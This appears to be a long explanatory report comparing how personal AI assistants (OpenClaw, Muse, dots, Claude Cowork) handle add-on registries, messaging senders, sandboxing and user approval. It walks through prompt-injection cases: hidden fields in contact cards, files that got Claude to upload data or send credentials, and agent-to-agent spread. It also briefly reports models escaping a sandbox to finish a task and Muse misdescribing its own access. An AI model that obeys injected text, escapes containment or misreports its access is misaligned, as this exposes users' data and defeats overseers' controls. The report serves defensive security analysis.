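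A registry that blocked every flagged skill would lose a large part of its catalogue. By November, SkillSpector was advising against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues examined. If a registry only displays warnings, users may learn to ignore them. Yang and colleagues trace many false alarms to scanners that flag any sensitive operation, such as using a password, whether or not the skill needs it. A restaurant skill, for example, may need a password to sign in to a booking site. When the researchers rewrote one scanner's instructions to address these failures, its average accuracy score improved in eight of nine settings, so improving safety here doesn't have to reduce usefulness.

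### Open registries and reviewed connectors

An open registry gives people more add-ons, sooner. If a neighbourhood restaurant uses an obscure booking system, a customer can write a skill for it and publish it the same week. Some registries are even more open than ClawHub. Yang and colleagues found no scanner on two of the five they examined, including SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files.

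A company can instead offer only connectors that it has built or reviewed. The company then knows who is responsible for each connector, can limit it to a fixed set of actions, and can remove it for everyone at once. For a business's most sensitive systems, McKerchar recommends a strict version in which the agent chooses an action and fills in a few details, but can't alter the address or the credentials. The drawback, he notes, is that the agent can't improvise. For the neighbourhood restaurant, it would have to wait for somebody to build a connector, or leave the booking to the user.

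The value of reviewing add-ons depends on how thoroughly it is done. Koc and colleagues point to an earlier study of about 90,000 add-ons for Amazon's Alexa, which Amazon approved before publication. The researchers found weak vetting, incomplete disclosure of permissions, and developers who could change how an add-on worked after its approval. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Engadget. Checking that many closely, and again after each update, takes far more work than checking a dozen partners. Even a carefully vetted booking connector will pass along restaurant descriptions and customer reviews that strangers wrote.

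## Deciding who can give the assistant instructions through messaging apps

Once a user has connected her accounts to the assistant, anyone who can instruct it can use those accounts through it. The company that makes the assistant, or the person who sets up OpenClaw, therefore has to decide whose messages the assistant will act on.

Messaging apps suit assistants because users already know how to use them. People keep them open all day and can hand over an errand with a text or a voice note. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that many users pin the assistant's chat to keep it handy, much as they pin a chat with themselves.

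Messaging is also hard to secure because the user's own requests, her friends' jokes, a stranger's first message and a forwarded file all arrive in the same place and may all reach the model as text. The model depends on the software around it to check the sender and label the text correctly, and even correct labels don't reliably stop a prompt injection.

### From the messaging service to the model

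Suppose the user has added an OpenClaw assistant to the Friday dinner chat, and a guest writes, "can we make it 7:30?" *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how such a message travels from the messaging service to the model, and *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) covers many of the same stages. Something different can go wrong at each stage.

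1. The service delivers the message. It goes to an adapter, the part of OpenClaw that handles one particular messaging service. Some adapters ask the service for new messages at intervals. Others keep a web address open, called a webhook, to which the service sends them. An attacker who learns that address can send messages there too, so the service signs each genuine message with a code that depends on a shared secret. An adapter that doesn't check the signature may accept a forged message that names the owner as its sender.
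2. The adapter checks the sender. It looks for the guest on an allowlist, a list of people whose messages the assistant accepts. This fails if the adapter relies on a detail that the sender can change. Nor can the adapter tell whether the right person is holding the phone.
3. If the sender is new, the owner may have to approve them. OpenClaw calls this pairing, and in February 2026 it was the default for direct messages. Each request has an eight-character code that expires after an hour. Huang puts the number of possible codes at about 500 billion, and OpenClaw allows only three open requests per channel, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess one. The owner is more likely to approve an impostor who claims to be a friend with a new number.
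4. The adapter assigns the message to a session, meaning a conversation with its own history. Huang warns that a wrong setting can put several people's direct messages into one session. The assistant might then tell a guest something that the owner had told it privately.
5. The program adds the message to the model's context. A mistake here can give outside text too much authority. In one flaw that Suwansathit and colleagues describe, OpenClaw copied descriptive details of a Slack channel into the system prompt, where the model expects to find its standing instructions.
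6. The model decides what to do. It can misjudge the guest's request even if every earlier check worked, because those checks only establish who sent the message.

### Flaws in OpenClaw's messaging adapters

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified 190 security advisories, or notices of flaws, for OpenClaw from a February 2026 snapshot. Of these, 35 concerned the channel layer, the code that connects OpenClaw to messaging services, and affected 15 services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and iMessage. Thirteen described ways to get past an allowlist, ten described webhooks that didn't properly verify where a message came from, and twelve described an adapter leaking credentials or letting injected content through to the model.

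By mid-April, the channel layer accounted for 119 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories. Part of the rise is probably due to the number of people looking for flaws, since OpenClaw's code is public and the program had become popular very quickly. The figures therefore can't show whether its messaging is less secure than that of Muse or dots, whose code outsiders can't inspect in the same way.

All 13 allowlist flaws came from trusting names that people can change. Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each account a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change. OpenClaw accepted either. If an owner had allowed "alice", anyone who changed their display name to "alice" could give the assistant instructions. Telegram has permanent numeric IDs and optional usernames. A user can give up a username, and whoever claimed it next would have inherited the first user's access to the assistant.

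OpenClaw's developers had deliberately accepted names because it's easier to type a friend's username than to find out a long number. One of the program's automated tests checked that Telegram usernames worked; since the fix, it checks that OpenClaw rejects them. The developers also supplied a repair tool that replaces each username in an existing allowlist with its numeric ID. Owners could therefore update without locking out their friends, although the tool presumably can't tell whether a username has already passed to someone else.

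Some of the webhook flaws had a similar origin. Adapters made exceptions to the signature check for messages that seemed to come from the same computer or through a proxy (an intermediary server), and in real installations these exceptions could disable the check entirely. OpenClaw's documentation offered the exception for Twilio, a service for calls and texts, as a "less secure" option, but allowing it at all was a mistake. In one of the leaks, an adapter wrote its Telegram bot token, which gives control of the assistant's Telegram account, to a log file.

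Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three groups to one cause. Developers wrote each adapter separately, following the conventions of its messaging service, and OpenClaw had no shared code for identifying senders, verifying webhooks or handling credentials. Developers could therefore repeat one another's mistakes. The researchers argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13 allowlist flaws.

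That assumes the shared check would have used the permanent ID. If it hadn't, one mistake would have exposed every channel, but reviewers would have had one piece of code to examine instead of fifteen. Requiring new adapters to use shared checks might delay each one a little, which seems acceptable because the fixes mostly removed an unsafe option and needed no new cryptography.

### Contacts and locations that the owner forwards

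An allowlist doesn't help when the user forwards the attacker's text to her own assistant. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes attacks through contact cards and map locations. The attacker hides an instruction in a part of the card that the app doesn't show, then gives the user a reason to forward the card to her assistant, such as an invitation to look up a business.

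OpenClaw marked text from web pages as untrusted, but it inserted contact names and location labels into the owner's message without marking them. When Imperva hid instructions in these fields, the model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, downloaded and ran the attacker's program, which only created an empty file in these tests. The same instruction failed when Imperva hid it in a picture, probably because developers have trained models against this well-known trick. Imperva, which sells security products, gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attacks would work.

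OpenClaw's developers responded in version 2026.4.23 by sending these fields to the model separately, marked as untrusted. Users lose no functionality, since they can still forward a restaurant's location and ask how to get there, but a model may still obey the marked text. Imperva found similar handling in other assistants and points out that no common standard governs how software should pass contacts and locations to a model.

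### Owner only, named contacts, groups or anyone

Opening the assistant to more people makes more shared errands possible and gives more people influence over what it does.

| Who may instruct the assistant | What becomes possible | Who can steer it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner only | The owner's own errands, with the owner relaying what other people want | The owner, anyone holding her unlocked phone, and the authors of whatever the assistant reads |
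| Named contacts | A partner adds to the grocery order, or a friend asks to move a meeting | Those contacts as well, and anyone who takes over their accounts |
| Members of a group chat | The assistant collects replies and settles the dinner with everyone | Every member, including people who join later |
| Anyone | Customers book appointments, or strangers ask about something for sale | Anyone who can find the assistant, including people who try thousands of messages |

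Owner-only access is the simplest to enforce and enough for most errands. To avoid relaying the whole dinner chat, the user could let the assistant read it but start work only when she asks. The allowlist then protects her less than she might expect, because it only controls who can start a task, and everyone in the chat can still influence that task through the messages the assistant reads.

Named contacts don't all need the same permissions. A user might let her partner add milk to the Instacart order but not ask what is in her inbox. If only the model enforces that difference, a persuasive message can get around it. The software can enforce it more reliably by checking who made the request and giving the model only the tools that person may use.

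In a group chat, everyone sees the assistant's answers. If someone innocently asks why the user can't come earlier, the answer could reveal a private appointment to all five guests. Huang recommends explicit rules about who in a group can interact with the assistant. The company can also give the group its own session with access only to the user's free and busy hours. The assistant then can't explain why the user is busy, but few users would want it to.

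Huang rates open direct messages as a critical risk in OpenClaw, because strangers can flood the assistant with malicious messages, use it for spam or probe it for weaknesses on a large scale. Yet a hairdresser who wants bookings from new customers has to accept messages from strangers. She would do better with a separate assistant that can see free appointments and book one but has no connection to her email or bank.

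### The people on the other side

Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked Faff, a personal-assistant service on WhatsApp, to book a courier. Mint reports that the delivery worker begged him to stop the AI calls. "It's calling me every single minute, and I can't do my work," the man said. The errand ended up booked on three platforms, and Sanjeed had to escalate the problem to end the calls and wait for a refund.

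This is a single anecdote, but the incentive behind it is general. An assistant can make another call with almost no effort, but each call interrupts whoever answers. Booking three couriers may also get the user a faster pickup, but two drivers then make the trip for nothing. A company that measures only how quickly its customer's task gets done will miss these effects on other people. It could limit how often the assistant calls and make it cancel one booking before trying another, though some errands would then take longer.

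A rule that only the owner may give instructions would make the courier's problem worse if the assistant applied it literally. "Stop calling me" is an instruction from an outsider, and the assistant should follow it. It should also comply when a restaurant asks it to call back after five. People outside the allowlist need to be able to refuse, correct a mistake or end the conversation, but this shouldn't let them see the owner's data or spend her money.

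The courier at least knew that he was dealing with an AI. The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This is harder when an assistant writes from the user's own account, because the recipient has good reason to think the user wrote the message. Disclosure may put the user at a disadvantage, since some people will hang up on an AI or bargain harder with it. But it lets the other person ask for a human or check a confident claim before relying on it.

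An assistant can also make promises in its user's name. Jatin Sandilya, who runs an insurance brokerage in New York, told Mint that Muse helped sell his bed and mattress by talking to the buyer on Facebook Marketplace without involving him. A seller might be happy to let an assistant answer questions about a mattress, but not accept half the price or promise Sunday delivery.

An assistant allowed to talk to buyers for a seller shouldn't automatically be allowed to agree to a deal. The seller can set a lowest price in advance, which keeps the sale moving, or have the assistant say that it needs to check with her. Whether an unauthorised promise legally binds her depends on the country and the circumstances, but a buyer who has already hired a van will lose money if she backs out.

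### Which assistants may operate on WhatsApp

A messaging company can also keep an assistant off its service. OpenAI, Perplexity and several smaller companies offered chatbots on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business Platform, which lets businesses connect their software to the service. Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions* explains that on 15 October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the platform's terms to exclude companies whose main service on it is AI. The ban applied immediately to new services and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. A travel company, for example, could still use AI to answer customers' questions, and Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available to everyone.

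Meta said it had built the platform for customer support and updates. According to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*, the company complained that general-purpose chatbots added to the message volume and needed a different kind of support. Money was probably a motive too. BGR's *Meta Wants AIs Like ChatGPT Gone From Your WhatsApp Chats* notes that Meta couldn't charge AI companies for this use, and the ban also removed competitors to Meta AI.

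None of these explanations is about security, though security could justify some restrictions. WhatsApp could require assistants to verify senders, limit how often they contact people, and suspend services that pester couriers. But Meta's ban excluded general-purpose rivals whatever their safeguards.

The platform does have one rule that protects users from unwanted messages. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) explains that a business can send ordinary service messages only in response to a user, within a 24-hour window. The rule also hinders an assistant that works in the background. If a restaurant confirms a table two days after the user last wrote, the assistant can't send her an ordinary message to say so.

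Competition authorities treated the ban as a possible abuse of WhatsApp's dominant position. The Italian authority was already investigating how Meta built Meta AI into WhatsApp and extended the case to the new terms in November 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*. Italy and Brazil later adopted interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. The European Commission opened its own case in December.

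In March 2026 Meta readmitted rival assistants to WhatsApp in Europe for a fee. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* reports charges of €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. At those rates, arranging a dinner in twenty replies would have cost the assistant's maker about €1 to €2.65. Marvin von Hagen, whose company makes the Poke assistant and had complained to regulators, said this pricing made it as impossible to operate on WhatsApp as the ban had.

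The Commission agreed that the fee amounted to a ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the terms that applied before October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said that Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its policy and that the order would last until June 2029 at the latest. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that, in its full decision, the Commission also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion.

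Meta said it would appeal. Engadget's *EU orders Meta to stop blocking rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp* reports Meta's objection that the order lets some of the world's largest companies use the platform without paying. That objection is fair about OpenAI but doesn't fit the smaller companies. The Turkish competition authority, which also ordered Meta to admit rivals, found that some of these companies had built their whole business around messaging apps.

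Under its policy updated on 15 October 2026, Meta lets general-purpose assistants use the business platform only where the law requires it to. They can operate free of charge in Türkiye and the European Economic Area, where Meta says it stopped charging on 13 May, before the Commission's order. In Brazil they must pay for each message. A user in Lisbon can therefore choose among rival assistants on WhatsApp, but under Meta's terms a user in London or New York cannot. It is less clear how the terms apply to a service like Faff, which operates on WhatsApp in India, because some such services use human assistants as well as AI.

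## Deciding where the assistant runs and what it can reach

An assistant can use whatever is accessible from the computer it runs on. On the user's own laptop, that may include tax documents, saved passwords and signed-in websites that she never thought of connecting. Running the assistant on a separate machine in the cloud limits it to what someone has put there. Whoever deploys the assistant therefore has to choose which computer it runs on as well as which accounts it can use.

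OpenClaw usually runs on the user's computer, with the user's permissions. Muse and dots run on cloud machines that Meta and OpenAI set up for them. These companies rely on isolation, which means running the assistant where it can't reach other systems, other users' data or the real passwords. Isolation limits the damage when a model is tricked, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising tricks.

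### An assistant with its owner's powers

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found that the program typically runs with the same privileges as its user. It can generally open any file, run any command and install any software that the user can.

A large part of OpenClaw's appeal is that it can use the files and programs already on the user's computer. It can find a restaurant voucher in the downloads folder and use a browser where the user is already signed in to the booking site. Nobody has to build a connector for those programs.

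An attacker who tricks OpenClaw gains the same powers. Hidden text on a restaurant's page could make OpenClaw run a command that copies private files unrelated to the booking. The command could also change OpenClaw itself, because the program can edit its own code and settings. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM warn that an injected instruction could in theory switch off the security features one after another. If the owner lets the computer run administrator commands without a password, as some do, the attacker could also change the user's passwords and keep control of the machine.

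The researchers didn't carry out this attack. They ran penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system) on two other products, and their case about OpenClaw is an argument about its design. The wider danger comes from OpenClaw's ability to act as the user, so developers can't fix it the way they can fix an ordinary bug, such as a flaw from early 2026 that let an attacker run code on the owner's computer after a single click.

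OpenClaw has a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running commands, web searches and the browser. It uses Docker, a common tool that runs software in containers, each with its own files and limited access to the rest of the computer. But in February, OpenClaw ran the main session (the owner's conversation with the assistant) outside the sandbox unless the owner changed the setting.

Version 2.0 made OpenClaw easier to install but didn't turn the sandbox on automatically. The technology news site The Register criticised this in its review. It also criticised OpenClaw for saving passwords and access keys to disk unencrypted, and for introducing shared sessions with no security boundaries on the network or in the file system. It argued that the foundation had made OpenClaw accessible to more people without making it secure by default. This criticism is fair, since the people who most need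 an easy installer are probably the least likely to look for the sandbox setting.

### Why the maintainers leave so much to the owner

In January, an OpenClaw maintainer who goes by the name Shadow warned on the chat service Discord that anyone who couldn't understand how to run a command line would find the project "far too dangerous" to use safely. On this view, OpenClaw is a tool for experts, who can decide for themselves how much of their computer to expose, but that position was easier to defend before version 2.0.

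OpenClaw can put public sessions, in which outsiders write, into a sandbox while leaving the owner's session outside. This makes sense if the main danger is that the wrong person will give the assistant an order. It helps less against prompt injection, because even when the owner asks the assistant to compare restaurants, it reads web pages that strangers wrote.

Stricter settings can also go wrong. Eykholt and colleagues credit the maintainers with steadily adding protections, many of them allowlists, but found the resulting rules hard to follow. Rules can apply to the whole installation or to one agent, session or tool, and a complicated order of precedence settles conflicts. An owner may loosen a rule to get an errand done. She may also write a rule that doesn't do what she meant, and OpenClaw's automatic audit can miss this because the rule is valid.

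### Installations open to the internet

An owner who runs OpenClaw at home may want to manage it from elsewhere. A setting on its gateway determines which computers can connect. If she opens the gateway to the whole internet without a proper login, a stranger who finds it can give the assistant orders directly, without needing a prompt injection. The allowlists on her messaging channels don't stop him, because he connects through the gateway instead.

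Security researchers were warning about exposed and badly configured OpenClaw installations by January 2026. In March, the Chinese government restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the danger of leaks and unauthorised deletions.

Owners can reach a home installation more safely through a private network that only their devices can join. Tailscale, which sells software for such networks, promotes it as a way to make OpenClaw safer, but it is one more thing for the owner to install and maintain. With a cloud assistant, the company configures the connection once for everyone, so a careful company can rule out unsafe connections.

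Some people run the assistant on a spare computer instead. This costs little if they already own one, but it only helps if the computer holds nothing private. Jason Aten used a spare Mac mini that still had a copy of his messages.

### How Meta divides Muse's computer

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that an attacker might already control the agent. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains the design in detail. Sheasha is an engineer and vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built Muse, so this is the company's own account of a system it wants people to trust.

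Each user gets a virtual machine (VM), which is software that behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. Many VMs can share one physical server while remaining separate. A Muse VM has a browser, storage and enough computing power to run programs the agent writes. It also holds the user's data and the credentials for her connected accounts. Some data leaves the VM, including text the language model needs to produce a response.

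Meta splits the VM into two areas. The agent's main program runs in a restricted container, together with its tools and the user's working files. Security services run outside the container, where the agent can't alter them.

A program can have "root" access, meaning full administrator powers, inside the container. Linux treats it as an ordinary user everywhere else on the VM, so taking over the container doesn't give an attacker control of the whole machine. Meta also blocks some of the requests that programs in the container can make to the operating system. For example, they can't inspect other programs' memory or reconfigure the network.

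Four protections surround the container or handle what leaves it:

- Safety classifiers, which are separate models, check what goes to the main model and what comes back. Among other things, they look for prompt injections.
- A credential store keeps the real passwords and access tokens. The agent works with surrogate credentials, stand-ins that other software exchanges for the real ones outside the model's reach. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* reports that this exchange happens at the network boundary, as a request leaves.
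- The Sentinel, which Meta describes as a separate agent, controls outgoing traffic. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it, and it asks the user for permission when necessary.
- One-time payment cards come from Stripe's Link. Wheatley (2026), in *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*, notes that the agent therefore never has the user's actual card details.

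The container and the security services share one operating system, so a serious flaw in Linux could still let an attacker cross from one to the other. The attacker would then have to break out of the VM to reach another user.

In September, Tom's Hardware reported that Muse could run terminal commands on its server, and that people had used this to identify the server's AMD processors. Meta deliberately lets the agent run commands inside its container, and a program can often identify the processor it is running on from inside a container, so the report does not by itself show that anyone escaped it.

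### The path of the dinner deposit

For the Friday dinner, the parts of Muse's design would work together roughly like this:

1. The user asks for the booking in the Muse app, which connects directly to her VM. The agent starts work inside the container.
2. The agent asks the calendar service for Friday's entries, using a surrogate credential. Software outside the container puts in the real access token as the request leaves. The calendar service receives a normal request, and the model never sees the token.
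3. The agent sends the calendar entries, the group chat and the restaurant's web page to the model. The safety classifiers check this material and the model's response, which gives them a chance to catch hidden instructions on the page.
4. The agent finds a table for six at 7:30 and fills in the booking form. If the site requires a login, the credential store supplies the password. According to TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Muse AI agent*, Meta says that even the part of Muse that operates the browser doesn't see it.
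5. Submitting the form sends information to the internet, so the Sentinel has to approve it.
6. The restaurant wants a $60 deposit. Once the user approves the payment, Link creates a card number for it, and the restaurant charges that number.
7. The agent writes to the guests with the time and place. The Sentinel checks these messages too.

Surrogate credentials keep the user's password, calendar token and real card number from an attacker, even one who controls the agent throughout. They don't protect the information the agent gets by using them, so the attacker would still see her appointments and the group chat, which the agent has to read to arrange the dinner.

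### What each part stops

| Part of the design | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| One VM per user | One user's hijacked assistant reading another user's data | Anything the assistant does with its own user's accounts |
| Restricted container | The agent switching off its safety checks or reading stored passwords | Damage to the user's working files inside the container |
| Safety classifiers | Injections that the classifiers recognise | Wording they haven't learned to recognise |
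| Surrogate credentials | Theft of a password or token for use elsewhere | Misuse of the account through the assistant |
| Sentinel | Data going to a destination it rejects | A harmful message that looks like normal use of an approved service |
| One-time card | Further purchases with a stolen card number | A single payment to a fraudster |

The one-time card is a good but narrow protection. If the user approves a deposit to a fake restaurant, Link still creates a valid card number and the fraudster gets the money. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists purchase protections for damaged or lost goods, price drops and returns, but these were evidently written for shipped goods.

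The Sentinel has the hardest task. It can easily refuse to send files to an unknown server, but a booking form has to go to the restaurant. If the form's "special requests" field contains the host's home address, the Sentinel has to determine whether the restaurant needs it, as it would for a delivery but not for a table reservation. A message to the group chat is even harder to check, because the destination is the one the user intended and only the content might be wrong.

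The Sentinel may also fail at the easier job. TechRadar's Norwegian article *Meta Muse leste en forfatters private meldinger uten tillatelse* mentions a security researcher who found that Muse could be manipulated into sending voice recordings to an attacker's server. The article doesn't explain how the attack worked or whether Muse asked the user first, so it is only weak evidence about how often the Sentinel fails to stop such attacks.

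### When stolen data leaves through an approved service

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Cowork, the company's desktop assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. The code can contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork can't work without.

An outside researcher placed a file in the user's work folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The program that checks outgoing traffic allowed the upload because the destination was an approved address. Anthropic concedes that the data got out even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

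Anthropic mistakenly assumed that approving an address only determined where data could go. Approval also gave Claude access to every function at that address, including uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic then added a check inside the VM that accepts only requests carrying that VM's own session token, so the attacker's key no longer works there. Users can still do everything they could before.

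For the dinner, approving a booking service could therefore also give the assistant access to the service's messages, reviews and account settings. A connector that can only search for tables and make a booking would prevent most of this extra access.

Injected instructions can also spread through messages between assistants. Willison's blog quotes a passage about agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages. According to the passage, email, WhatsApp or shared documents could carry such instructions between personal agents such as Muse. An injected assistant might message the five dinner guests, whose own assistants would read the message and pass it on. Separate VMs wouldn't prevent this, because each assistant would only be sending and reading messages, as its user wants it to.

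### Dots and Claude

OpenAI publicly describes a design for dots that is broadly similar to Meta's, with separate cloud computers and hidden card details. It also limits background research to read-only access, a protection that doesn't depend on judging where data can safely be sent. A dot hijacked during that research could read the inbox but not send anything from it, even to an approved service.

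Anthropic uses different designs for different products. In the ordinary chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Little can go wrong there, but Claude has no lasting workspace and can't access the files on the user's computer. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's machine inside a sandbox that lets it read files and change those in its workspace but blocks the network by default. Cowork runs in a virtual machine and can access only the folders the user selects, while the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

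An assistant can run on a user's computer without being able to do everything the user can. Cowork users, for example, can give it read-only access to one folder, or let it edit files but not delete them. Anthropic chose a firm boundary for Cowork because office workers, unlike most programmers, can't be expected to judge whether a technical command is safe. Most people who book dinners with Muse can't be expected to judge that either.

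Surrogate credentials can also be used when the assistant runs on the user's own computer. Hermes, an assistant from Nous Research, can run there in a Docker sandbox. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* explains that this sandbox normally holds the real keys to outside services, which a hijacked agent could print out. With the proxy, the sandbox holds only stand-ins, and a program outside it swaps them for the real keys as requests leave. An attacker who steals the stand-ins can't use them from his own computer.

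An experiment at Anthropic shows why it matters where real credentials are kept. In February 2026, a member of its security team tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code what looked like routine instructions. One step was to read a file of cloud passwords and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 out of 25 attempts. The request came from its own user, so the model had little basis for detecting the attack. Anthropic concluded that only the environment Claude ran in could have stopped it, by keeping the file out of reach and blocking the transfer.

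### Cloud machines with weak isolation

Moving an assistant to the cloud doesn't by itself isolate it. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues broke into two cloud-based products, both from companies with formal security reviews.

Researchers hid instructions in a bug report for an assistant that fixed bugs in software projects, and the assistant ran commands that gave the researchers control of its container. Its developers had allowed only certain commands, but some of these could start other programs. From the container, the researchers could connect to their own server and reach internal storage that held copies of other projects' code. The company's monitoring didn't raise an alarm because the activity came from one of its trusted services.

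The other product let customers build chatbots. Its containers had no limits on outgoing connections and kept data from earlier sessions, so one customer might have been able to see another's data.

On paper, Meta's design addresses each of these weaknesses by giving every user a separate VM and using the Sentinel to check outgoing traffic. The implementation could still have flaws. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software had held up well, while its own most serious incident came from a component it had built itself. Meta also built the Sentinel itself, and the Sentinel hasn't been exposed to attackers for nearly as long as Linux has.

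These details matter more as models become more capable. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape from a sandbox to finish a task, without any attacker telling them to. An assistant that is good at working around obstacles, such as a fully booked restaurant, may also be able to get out of a badly built container.

### What isolation costs the user

The most obvious drawback of a cloud assistant is that it lacks direct access to the files and programs on the user's own computer. It can't find the voucher in her downloads folder unless she uploads it or keeps it in a connected service. This hardly matters for the dinner, since the calendar, the booking site and the payment are all online, but it matters much more to someone who wants help sorting twenty years of photos on a home computer.

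Companies can restore some of this access, but doing so weakens the isolation. Meta's Mac app can read local messages if the user permits it, and Muse's built-in Tailscale can link the cloud machine to devices on the user's private network. Aten's dispute with Meta concerned the Mac app, where the VM's isolation offered no protection. Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs later acknowledged that Muse had described its own access incorrectly, although Meta did not admit to any unauthorised access.

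Cloud machines can also work poorly with ordinary websites. AI Central cites a Reuters report in which Meta employees testing Muse complained of repeated forced logouts. The cause isn't clear, but many websites treat a sign-in from an unfamiliar computer as suspicious.

### Setup, computing and support

Someone has to build and maintain the isolation. With OpenClaw, this is the owner, who may have to install Docker and work out why a sandboxed tool can no longer find a file. NanoClaw, a rival, runs its agents in containers by default, so its users have less of this work to do. Meta and OpenAI do the work themselves, which is easier for users but slows development. Sheasha writes that making Muse safer took most of the project's effort.

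Stronger isolation also tends to need more computing power. Anthropic's guide for developers compares four methods:

| Method | Strength of isolation | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox built into the operating system | Good | Very low |
| Docker container | Depends on the setup | Low |
| gVisor, a container with an added protective layer | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
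| Virtual machine | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

Meta chose the most demanding of these methods and gives every user a machine that keeps working after they close the app. Muse is free for light use, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. These prices also have to cover the language model, so we can't tell from them how much the isolation costs.

A VM can fail in ways that a simpler program doesn't. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside its VM, and when the VM didn't start, Claude couldn't respond at all. Anthropic then moved the part that communicates with the model outside the VM but still runs code inside it. Claude can now help the user fix a VM that won't start, and Anthropic believes the change made little difference to security. Businesses also complained that the VM's isolation kept their security software from monitoring what Claude was doing.

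Despite these drawbacks, isolation can save the user time, because an assistant that can't damage anything outside its workspace doesn't have to ask before each step inside it. When Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%.

### Trusting the company instead of the computer

An OpenClaw user keeps her files and stored passwords on her own machine, but if she uses a cloud model, the text it needs still goes to an outside company. A Muse user keeps a working copy of much of her personal data on Meta's servers. She doesn't have to secure the computer herself, but she has to trust Meta's engineers, its employees and its future decisions. AI Central reports that company policy restricts employees' access to this data, but encryption doesn't prevent it.

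Meta promises not to share conversations or the contents of the VM with its advertising systems, and to let users opt out of having their interactions train its models. Users can't easily check either promise.

Many people are reluctant to trust Meta with their passwords. In an Oppenheimer survey cited in Gadget Flow's *First impressions*, 8% of Americans said they would, compared with 30% for Google. The survey didn't measure how secure either company is, but even a well-isolated assistant is of little use to people who won't connect their accounts to it.

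With central storage, a flaw in a company's shared systems could also expose many users at once, while a badly configured OpenClaw installation exposes one household. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes such a flaw, which exposed conversations and access tokens on employees' test machines. Meta fixed the flaw before launch and could do so for everyone, whereas each OpenClaw owner has to install an update.

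### The Confidential VM

To address the problem of trust, Meta plans to offer Muse Confidential VM, a version that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Meta says that even it couldn't then read the user's data or conversations with Muse. AI Central reports that Meta recruited Moxie Marlinspike to design it. He founded Signal and designed WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, which lends the plan some credibility.

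Protecting a user's data on a server is harder for an assistant than for a messaging service. A messaging service only has to carry encrypted text between people, but an assistant has to read the text and act on it, often while the user's phone is off. The usual approach is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a virtual machine's memory encrypted and decrypts data only inside the chip. The user's device can check that the machine is running the expected software before giving it the decryption key.

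In the current design, text leaves the VM so that the language model can process it. If that text were readable on the model's servers, encrypting the VM would protect the stored files but not a group chat that Muse had just sent out for analysis. Keeping Meta out entirely would require similar protection on those servers.

Stronger privacy would probably make some safety work harder. If Meta can't see inside the VM, its staff can't easily investigate why Muse booked the wrong restaurant, or notice that the same attack is hitting thousands of users. Users who lose their key might also lose their data, unless Meta offers a recovery method that doesn't give the company access.

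The Confidential VM would protect the user from Meta's employees and from someone who broke into Meta's servers, but not from prompt injection, because the agent inside the encrypted machine would still read the restaurant's page and could follow instructions planted there.

The Confidential VM wasn't part of the launch. Meta announced it in September for "later this year" and doesn't appear to have released it yet. Meta has said it will publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but AI Central found no date for either. For now, Muse users have the ordinary Secure VM, and their privacy from Meta depends on the company following its own rules.

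## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

An assistant on an isolated machine can compare restaurants without affecting anyone, but booking a table, paying a deposit and writing to the guests all affect other people. The company providing the assistant therefore has to decide when it should stop and ask for the user's approval. If it asks too rarely, the user finds out about mistakes only after they happen, and if it asks too often, she may start approving requests without reading them.

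### Five ways to give permission

| Arrangement | How it works for the dinner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | The user confirms each calendar search, web page, form and message | She stops reading the prompts, or isn't there to answer them |
| Approve by category | The assistant reads freely but asks before it pays or sends anything | One category can include both trivial and serious actions |
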